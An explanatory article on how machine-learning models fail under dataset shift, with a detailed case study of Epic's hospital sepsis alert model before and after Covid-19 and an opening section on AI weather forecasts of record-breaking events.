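# How AI systems fail when the world changes: evidence from fast-changing, high-risk fields

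## What changes, and why a model trained on the past can fail

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples. Its builders collect past cases, each with some inputs (such as a patient's blood tests) and a known outcome (whether the patient had the disease). A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely fit those outcomes, and people then use the model on new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Hospitals use such models to raise alarms about patients, weather services use them to forecast storms, security firms use them to catch malicious software, and taxi companies use them to drive cars. In all these fields, the world keeps changing after training ends, as when a disease recedes, an attacker rewrites some code, or a city closes a road. These changes cause dataset shift, the term researchers use for any difference between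 a model's training data and the data it is used on.

Developers usually test a model before release by holding back part of the data, training on the rest and counting the errors on the part held back. This can show that a model has merely memorised its examples, but it can't detect a change in the world, because the held-back cases come from the same hospital and the same years as the training cases, with the same record-keeping habits. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this internal validation and distinguish it from external validation, which tests the model on people from another place, period or setting. A time split, which trains the model on earlier data and tests it on later data, is a partial step towards external validation.

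Machine learning theory makes the same assumption. Its guarantees about error on new cases hold when training and future cases come from one fixed distribution, meaning that each kind of case keeps turning up at the same rate. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the use of these models in cars, medical robots and power grids. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the committee writes that algorithms and theory built this way break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of induction. Ten years of records, for example, cannot settle whether the eleventh year will resemble them. Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, treats such changes in distribution, known as dataset shift, as a case of this problem and asks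 what justifies applying a correlation to other times and places.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as a difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

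P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

There are two ways to calculate the chance that a case has certain inputs and a certain outcome. The first multiplies how common the inputs are by the chance of the outcome given those inputs. The second multiplies how common the outcome is by the chance that a case with that outcome has those inputs. Each of the main kinds of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other unchanged.

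In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller whose inputs are the numbers of vehicles in each lane. When traffic grows, the controller receives lane counts that were rare in training. This can cause errors even though the right answer for any given count has not changed, because the model has only an estimate of P(y|x), which is good where training examples were plentiful and may be far off where they were few. Even a perfect estimate can produce more errors if the new mix of inputs contains more hard cases.

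In label shift, the proportion of each class, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka imagines a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used where only 10% is spam. Spam looks the same as before, but a doubtful message is now less likely to be spam, so a filter still calibrated to 50% spam will flag too many legitimate messages.

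Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Many researchers call it concept drift when it happens over time. For example, after a new road changes where drivers are going, the same number of cars in each lane at a junction may lead to a quite different queue five minutes later. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest of the three kinds of shift to handle. The model was trained to estimate P(y|x), and more data from before the change only makes its estimate of the old relationship more precise.

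Researchers have not always defined these terms the same way. In a 2012 review, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that one earlier paper had defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), although the term usually means that P(y|x) stays the same. Their own definitions limit covariate shift to problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. Knowing the direction of cause helps in practice because it suggests whether P(y|x) or P(x|y) is likely to stay the same.

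The inputs alone don't show which kind of change has occurred, so someone has to supply that knowledge. If fewer patients arrive at a clinic with a fever, the disease may have become rarer, which is label shift. Alternatively, a new strain may cause less fever. In that case P(x|y), the probability of the symptoms given the disease, has changed, and correcting for a rarer disease would make the predictions worse. Tasche (2023) makes the general point that different joint distributions of inputs and outcomes can match the observed inputs perfectly, so estimating how common each outcome has become is an ill-posed problem without a further assumption.

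Real changes also happen together. In winter, a hospital sees older patients and more influenza. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change, considering them rarer than the others and too hard to solve. Later researchers have been less willing to exclude them. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that arises when one follows the other. The three names are still useful because each type of shift needs a different correction. An estimate of the new label frequencies can be enough to correct for label shift, whereas concept shift generally requires new cases with known outcomes.

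### The same alarm at two prevalences

Label shift can make a model much less useful even when its basic abilities don't change. Suppose an alarm flags 80% of the patients who have a disease (its detection rate) and 10% of those who don't. Prevalence, the share of patients with the disease, then falls from 7% to 2%.

| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 700 | 200 |
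| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 560 | 160 |
| False alarms (10% of the rest) | 930 | 980 |
| All alarms | 1,490 | 1,140 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 38% | 14% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct. About five in eight alarms were false before the change, and about six in seven were false afterwards. The total number of alarms also fell, so a manager watching only that number might think the system had improved.

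A model's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, is the detection rate multiplied by the prevalence and divided by the frequency of all alarms, true and false. *Serum Cystatin 4 combined with routine clinical laboratory indicators*, a study of a screening model for gastrointestinal tumours, uses this formula to project from a test set with a prevalence of 62.2% to high-risk groups with prevalences of 5%, 10% and 15%. The positive predictive value measured on that test set would greatly overstate the model's performance in a screening clinic.

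Pure label shift does not change a model's AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), but it does disrupt calibration. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how scores are spread within each group, which pure label shift does not alter. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk turn out to have the disease. If a model was well calibrated at 7% prevalence, a patient with a stated risk of 30% has a true risk of about 10% once prevalence is 2%.

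Van Calster and colleagues show that a model can keep its AUROC while losing its calibration. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUROC of 0.91 in an external test. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Surgeons often set that threshold at 10%, which means accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each needed one. If the model loses its calibration, the same threshold produces a different trade-off from the one they chose.

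Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then resampled the held-out images so that the ratio of the most common class to the rarest ranged from 1 to 10. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and decision thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over. AUROC stayed steady throughout, so relying on it alone would miss these failures. Their correction needed only an estimate of the new prevalence, with no new labelled images, and it cut the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average. Only one of 53 earlier publications that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration. Because the resampling created pure label shift, the experiment shows only that the correction works when its underlying assumption holds.

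When AUROC falls, something more than label shift must have changed. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will get the next exercise right. They trained five models on samples from one school year and tested them on data from later years, up to four years on. All five lost AUROC as the training data aged, from about 0.03 for a simple model with about 2,000 adjustable parameters to about 0.17 for a network with 12.4 million. The share of correct answers also fell over the period, from 72.8% to 66.0%, but this change in P(y) could not have lowered AUROC by itself. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to concept drift, though a different mix of pupils could have contributed. Model size does not fully explain the differences in decline, since a network with about 734,000 parameters held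 up better than one with about 263,000.

### Robustness and sensitivity to change

Robustness is how well performance holds up across a stated set of changes. The National Academies define it with respect to a known range of disturbances in the input, so a model can be robust to fog but perform badly in snow. Sensitivity to change is a narrower measure of how much outputs, errors or losses change when one stated input or assumption changes. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the detection rate.) In the alarm example, the positive predictive value falls by an average of nearly five percentage points for each one-point drop in prevalence, while the detection rate stays the same.

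Low sensitivity can make a model wrong, as when a weather forecast barely changes even though the air pressure has collapsed. People usually want a model whose outputs change when the right answer changes and whose errors stay small as that happens. Anyone who calls a model "stable" therefore needs to specify which quantity is stable and under what change.

### Assumptions that no input records

So far the change has been somewhere in x or y. Some of the worst failures begin with a fact that everyone took for granted and so never wrote down. Three examples show how this can happen:

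- A lender's model predicts which borrowers will default, and the government then changes the bankruptcy rules. The application forms look the same as before, but the same form now goes with a different risk.
- A hospital adopts a new definition of a diagnosis. Identical patients who were non-cases in December are cases in January.
- An automated system passes doubtful cases to a human operator, on the expectation that one will answer within a minute. One night nobody does.

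The first two are concept shifts, and they arise partly because the data did not include which rule or definition was in force. If it had, the change would have appeared among the inputs, though the model would still have had no examples from the new regime. The third is the failure of a fallback that the system's design relied on, rather than a dataset shift. P(x,y) may be the same as in the training data, and the model as accurate as on the day of release, so comparing incoming data with training data will not detect the problem.

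Developers cannot write down every assumption in advance, because nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. Early AI researchers called this the qualification problem, as Dietterich (2017) recalls in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs there to be no potato in the tailpipe. Dietterich separates known unknowns, the uncertain things a system has some model of, from unknown unknowns, the parts of the world outside its model. Tests before release mostly deal with known unknowns. People can still write down the assumptions whose failure would do the most harm, as safety engineers do.

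### Shortcuts

A model can also depend on a feature of its training data that has nothing to do with the task, which researchers call shortcut learning. The standard example dates from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models using the methods described in the earlier papers.

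The problem was how teams had assembled the data. The 408 Covid-positive images came largely from figures in scientific publications, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis, so a model could score well by recognising the source. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

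DeGrave and colleagues then examined which parts of the images the networks relied on. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but frequently highlighted the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The image edges also mattered. When the team swapped those letters between a positive and a negative film, the model's log odds of Covid-19 for the negative film rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. The team also considered whether "positive" meant something different in the Spanish data, which would be concept shift. They relabelled those films so that only the ones with signs visible to a radiologist counted as positive, and the gap remained.

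The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent". Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, found giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast in an open Covid-19 collection from computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful sourcing still does not guarantee that a model will work as well on outside data. Performance dropped on such data even when DeGrave and colleagues trained only on images from one region of Spain.

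They also found that external validation can miss shortcuts, because it exposes only those that stop working at the new hospital. Some cues, such as the patient's position in the frame, differed between positives and negatives in both datasets, so a model could use them and still appear to work at the new hospital. The original test does not separate good models from bad ones either, since two models can score equally on it and perform differently later, a problem called underspecification.

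### Why speed and stakes compound

The National Academies define safety risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, so a 5% error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender is alarming in a car. Much of their report examines what happens when machine learning, which is built around how often errors occur, is used in fields where their severity matters most. The committee compares a leading image classifier, correct on 97.0% of pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because safety standards often count failures per hour of operation and ImageNet counts them per picture. Still, the classifier's error rate is about thirty million times the required rate, and the committee concludes that machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

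Safety engineers list the possible hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and make a documented argument that the system stays below that level within a defined operating domain, the conditions in which it is approved to work. A machine-learning component is specified by its training set instead of a written document, and the limits of a training set are hard to find. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers aim for a model that generalises across all environments. Dietterich, also a member, said that safety engineers worry about the worst case, while machine-learning researchers have generally looked at the average.

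An average error rate is a poor way to detect rare disasters. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions a day, ten of them in dangerous situations, such as a child running into the road. If its error rate rises from 5% to 50% in those ten and stays at 5% in the rest, the overall rate rises only to 5.45%, a change that would look like random variation on most days.

Since no training set covers everything, the committee wants systems to have an outer loop that detects when something is new, collects data on it, retrains the model and validates it again. Each step takes time, and the model usually stays in use meanwhile. If the error rate of a model handling 1,000 cases a day rises from 5% to 12% overnight, it makes 70 extra errors a day. If it takes 30 days to learn whether a loan went bad or a patient came back, nobody can measure the rise before then. If the repair and its checks take another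 20 days, the model makes 70 × 50, or 3,500, extra errors in total. This is a low estimate because it assumes the team spots the problem in the first day's results and starts work at once.

High stakes make each of the 3,500 errors more harmful. They also lengthen the 20 days, because a hospital or a regulator will rightly ask for more evidence before letting a new version near patients. Fast change can make every repair out of date before it is ready, as when conditions shift every 40 days and a repair takes 50. Drift statistics, which compare incoming inputs with the training data, can give a warning before outcomes arrive, but Tasche's difficulty applies to them too, because they may show that something has changed without showing which repair is needed.

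Updating a model faster can also do harm. Suppose a team skips most of the checks and releases its fix after 5 days instead of 20, with an error rate of 8% instead of the 5% a careful version would have had. By day 50, the hurried version has prevented 600 errors. It then makes 30 more errors a day than the careful version would, so its advantage is gone by day 70 unless someone replaces it. The National Academies warn that small changes to training data or model settings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, so 8% is not a pessimistic assumption.

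The newest data can also mislead, partly because the old model helped to produce them. In lending, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention, applicants whom the previous model rejected never get a loan, so nobody learns whether they would have repaid, and they are missing from the next training set. In medicine, a model may predict that a certain kind of patient will do badly under a treatment. Doctors then withhold the treatment, the patients do badly, and the prediction looks correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that models can score well on AUROC or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through such self-fulfilling predictions. A team that accepts an update because its accuracy went up may therefore be perpetuating the harm, and needs to follow what happens to patients to detect it.

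## A hospital sepsis model during the Covid-19 pandemic

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and its early signs are vague enough that doctors still miss cases. Early treatment saves lives, so an alarm that goes off a few hours before staff notice sepsis could be very valuable.

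Epic Systems sells the software in which many US hospitals keep their patient records, and the sepsis model runs inside that software. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every hospital then used the same fixed weights. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic advised a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

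### The 2021 validation

In 2021, Michigan researchers published an external validation of the model, covering 38,455 hospitalisations at their hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When most alerts are false, staff tend to stop responding to them, which hospitals call alert fatigue.

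Epic disputed the study in a statement to TechTarget, saying that the threshold flagged too many patients and that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and staff might otherwise have missed. Finding them would be a benefit, but staff would have had to review 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of the 183.

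Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what the model should predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong under Epic's own definition.

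Michigan's result was in line with those from other hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled results from 11 sites for the first version of the model and got an AUROC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. Higher prevalence alone would not change AUROC, so the patients there must have differed in other ways too. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Such patients probably have abnormal test results even without sepsis.

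### Doctors' suspicions as inputs

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis will usually order antibiotics, which raises the score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, a researcher comparing scores with outcomes will count the higher score as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. This problem is called label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

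Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first version's results depended on the timing of such orders. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 and calculated the AUROC three times, discarding more of the later scores each time. With every score up to discharge, it was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. They also dropped every score recorded after staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected). The AUROC then fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, and the model detected only 20% of the sepsis cases. In 85% of those cases, staff had placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria.

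Some of this fall occurs simply because the record contains little data early in a stay. To estimate the effect of this missing data, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. This suggests that missing data explains much of the Epic model's decline and doctors' orders explain some of the rest. The comparison is rough because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the basic model could hardly have fallen further.

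Label leakage also makes a model vulnerable to change. An antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis only while doctors order antibiotics for the same reasons as in the training data, and a new disease can give them other reasons.

### The first weeks of Covid-19

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the first version of the model at four health systems before and after each had its first Covid-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for selected weeks.

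| Week, relative to first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many relatively healthy patients were missing. Their absence would raise the share of patients with an alert even if the model and the remaining patients were unchanged, but at most from 9% to about 14%. That upper limit assumes that none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, which would leave the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients.

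The actual share was 21%, and cancelled surgery cannot explain why there were 410 more alerts a day than before. The timing supports this, since alerts rose by 31% between the second and third weeks after the first case, while the number of patients fell by only 3%.

Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong, Cao and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care, and people that ill often have failing organs. Other alerts may have been false because the model treated fever from a viral infection as a sign of sepsis. Changes in testing could also have contributed. If doctors began ordering the same tests for every patient with suspected Covid-19, a model that relied on test orders would have raised many patients' scores at once.

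The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot separate these explanations, and the increase in alerts does not prove that the model had become worse. Suppose 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, as in the Michigan validation. If about 50 of the 410 extra alerts were correct, the positive predictive value would have stayed the same, and if 100 were correct, it would have risen.

Even a correct alert could have led to the wrong response. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, which antibiotics can treat. Covid-19 is caused by a virus. The assumption that sepsis is usually bacterial lay outside the model, in the procedures staff followed after an alert.

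### Why Michigan switched the alerts off

Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported too many alerts. In their medical journal letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) use the episode as their main example of dataset shift. They call the alerts "spurious" and give two reasons. The mix of patients had changed, which is covariate shift. The pandemic had also "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is concept shift, because the same fever now pointed to a different illness.

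This account is plausible, and one of its authors chaired the committee that switched the model off. But the letter does not report how many alerts were correct and how many were false. Singh co-wrote both the letter and the 24-hospital study, which was published four months later and says only that dataset shift could have caused the increase.

Evidence from other models suggests that the ability to rank patients may have held up better than the alert counts imply. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* followed a model that predicted which patients at a British emergency department would need admission. When the pandemic began, attendances dropped suddenly and the share of patients admitted jumped, but the model's AUROC fell only slightly, with no detectable fall in the first few weeks. Patel and colleagues list results for another Epic model, which predicts whether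 patients will deteriorate. At Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 both for patients with Covid-19 and for those without. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that found the sepsis model itself had similar discrimination in the two groups, despite a large difference in alerts.

All of this is consistent with scores rising across the board while their order stayed much the same, so that a threshold of 6 caught far more people. If so, a higher threshold might have helped. But nobody at Michigan could have known this in April 2020 without outcomes to check against, and the nurses were already overloaded. Pausing was reasonable, and it probably did little harm, because Kamran and colleagues later found that the model rarely identified sepsis before doctors did.

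### Version 2

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can now tune the model using data from their own past patients. The inputs still include medication, so the new version still depends partly on doctors' decisions.

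Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each health system had tuned the model locally. The test was prospective, meaning the researchers used scores the software had produced in real time, when records could be incomplete or delayed. The old version ran silently on the same patients for comparison. Because the health systems could choose different thresholds, the researchers set each threshold at the score that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

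| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to detect 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had recognised sepsis, the new version had AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90. This is a large improvement in the area where Kamran and colleagues had found a weakness.

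The thresholds still differed between hospitals. A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. Epic has recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluation. In this test, that threshold would have detected fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At the other hospitals, it would have detected more than 60%, with more false alarms. Hospitals therefore need to choose a threshold from their own results, even after tuning.

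The last row of the table affects how the detection rates should be read. Scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The 60% detection rate applies to the remaining 70%, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

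Live alerts may also have inflated the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to help identify a suspected infection, so the alert can contribute to the sepsis label it is judged against. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live. All four systems were already using alerts from the old version, so a sudden change in doctors' behaviour is also less likely.

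### How much tuning helped, and how many alerts remain

The four-system study never tested the new version without local tuning, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an untuned copy on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned copies. The two studies used different hospitals and methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from the new design and training target.

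Tuttle and colleagues also showed how much the evaluation method affects the result. Like most researchers, they first used one score per hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This method produced the AUROC of 0.86. But staff have to respond to alerts as they arrive, without knowing which score will be the highest. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

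Hospitals have ways to reduce the burden of alerts, but each has a drawback. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, sorted patients into four risk groups and interrupted staff only for the top two. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for a patient for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of those left would still be false. In the Boston data, the same rule lowered the hour-by-hour AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alert, and silencing the model after that alert could hide a later, correct one.

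### What counts as sepsis

Sepsis has no single test, and the official definitions differ on who has it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, examined how the choice of definition affects a model's results. They tuned the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and ran it silently on 198,494 later ones. They then evaluated the same scores against three definitions: Sepsis-3, on which they had trained the model; SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally.

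| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns show results at thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. The same patients yield more than twice as many sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its positive predictive value is lower than under Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients meet the SEP-1 definition.

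The difference between the 0.63 from 2021 and the 0.82 to 0.92 from 2026 cannot all be credited to a better model, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The earlier study used a definition close to those of Medicare and the CDC, and the later one used Sepsis-3. The fair comparison is between the two versions on the same patients, where the gain is smaller but still clear.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for label leakage. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores from after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference, but excluding those from after the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, although the lactate result suggests that the model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

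Definitions can also change in effect without anyone rewriting them. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues describe how new US billing codes and payment rules roughly doubled the recorded cases of milder sepsis almost overnight. A pandemic could similarly change which patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition, under which infection is suspected when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. If doctors order both as a precaution for patients with a new virus, those whose organs are failing will count as sepsis cases, and the model's measured accuracy may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to bacterial infection.

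### What a new disease would still test

Local tuning is well suited to lasting differences between hospitals, such as one treating more cancer patients than another. The AUROC gap between the best and worst of the four systems fell from 0.19 with the old version to 0.10 with the new one, which is consistent with tuning having helped.

Retraining can also address slow change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested an intensive-care sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. A hospital that retrains its model every year or two has time to correct errors that build up this slowly.

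Covid-19 more than doubled the share of patients with sepsis alerts within three weeks of the first case. Even a tuned model may have been trained on data about a year old. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained its copy of the model on patients from the first five months of 2023 and began testing it in March 2024. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in its performance over the following five and a half months, but no new disease reached the hospitals in that time.

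Retraining during an outbreak would be difficult, because a hospital would have only a few weeks of relevant cases and would still be working out which patients had sepsis. The new data might also go out of date quickly. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of surgical patients, found that the abrupt changes of the first wave had partly reversed after several months. Raising the threshold is faster, but it helps only if the model still ranks patients correctly. Finlayson and colleagues recommend choosing a remedy that fits the cause, which can include switching the model off for a time. They also recommend giving staff an easy way to report problems. Nurses' reports led to the pause at Michigan.

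According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one. To help those considering the change, researchers could test the new version more directly with records that hospitals already hold. They could tune it on patients from 2019, run it on patients from spring 2020, and have doctors review a sample of charts to decide who had bacterial sepsis. The results would show whether the model still ranked patients correctly during the first wave, in which case it might only have needed a different threshold.

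## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test of how AI systems handle change than hospitals do, because the atmosphere obeys the same physics in every decade. A warming climate changes how often each state of the atmosphere occurs, but hardly changes how one state leads to the next. This kind of change is called covariate shift, and it is hardest to handle when a state is more extreme than anything in the training data. Such states are becoming more common. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that heat records over land are now broken several times as often as they would be in a stable climate.

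### Equations, networks and ensembles

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, starts from an estimate of current conditions and solves the equations of motion in short time steps. Researchers usually treat the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the standard to beat. Its versions include HRES, a single high-resolution run, and IFS-ENS, a set of 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions.

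A learned model replaces the physical equations with a neural network. Developers usually train the network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the global atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). They then feed each output back in as the next input until the forecast reaches the day they want. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Starting conditions generally come from physics-based systems too, so AI forecasts would suffer if physics-based modelling got worse, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out.

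Errors also grow differently in physics-based and AI models. In a physics-based model, a tiny disturbance grows very quickly and spreads from small scales to large ones, which is called the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no such growth in the usual AI models. They think the coarse training data explains both this lack of growth and the models' accuracy, because a network can learn how small-scale weather affects large-scale weather without reproducing the fast-growing errors at small scales. When they ran the AI model Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

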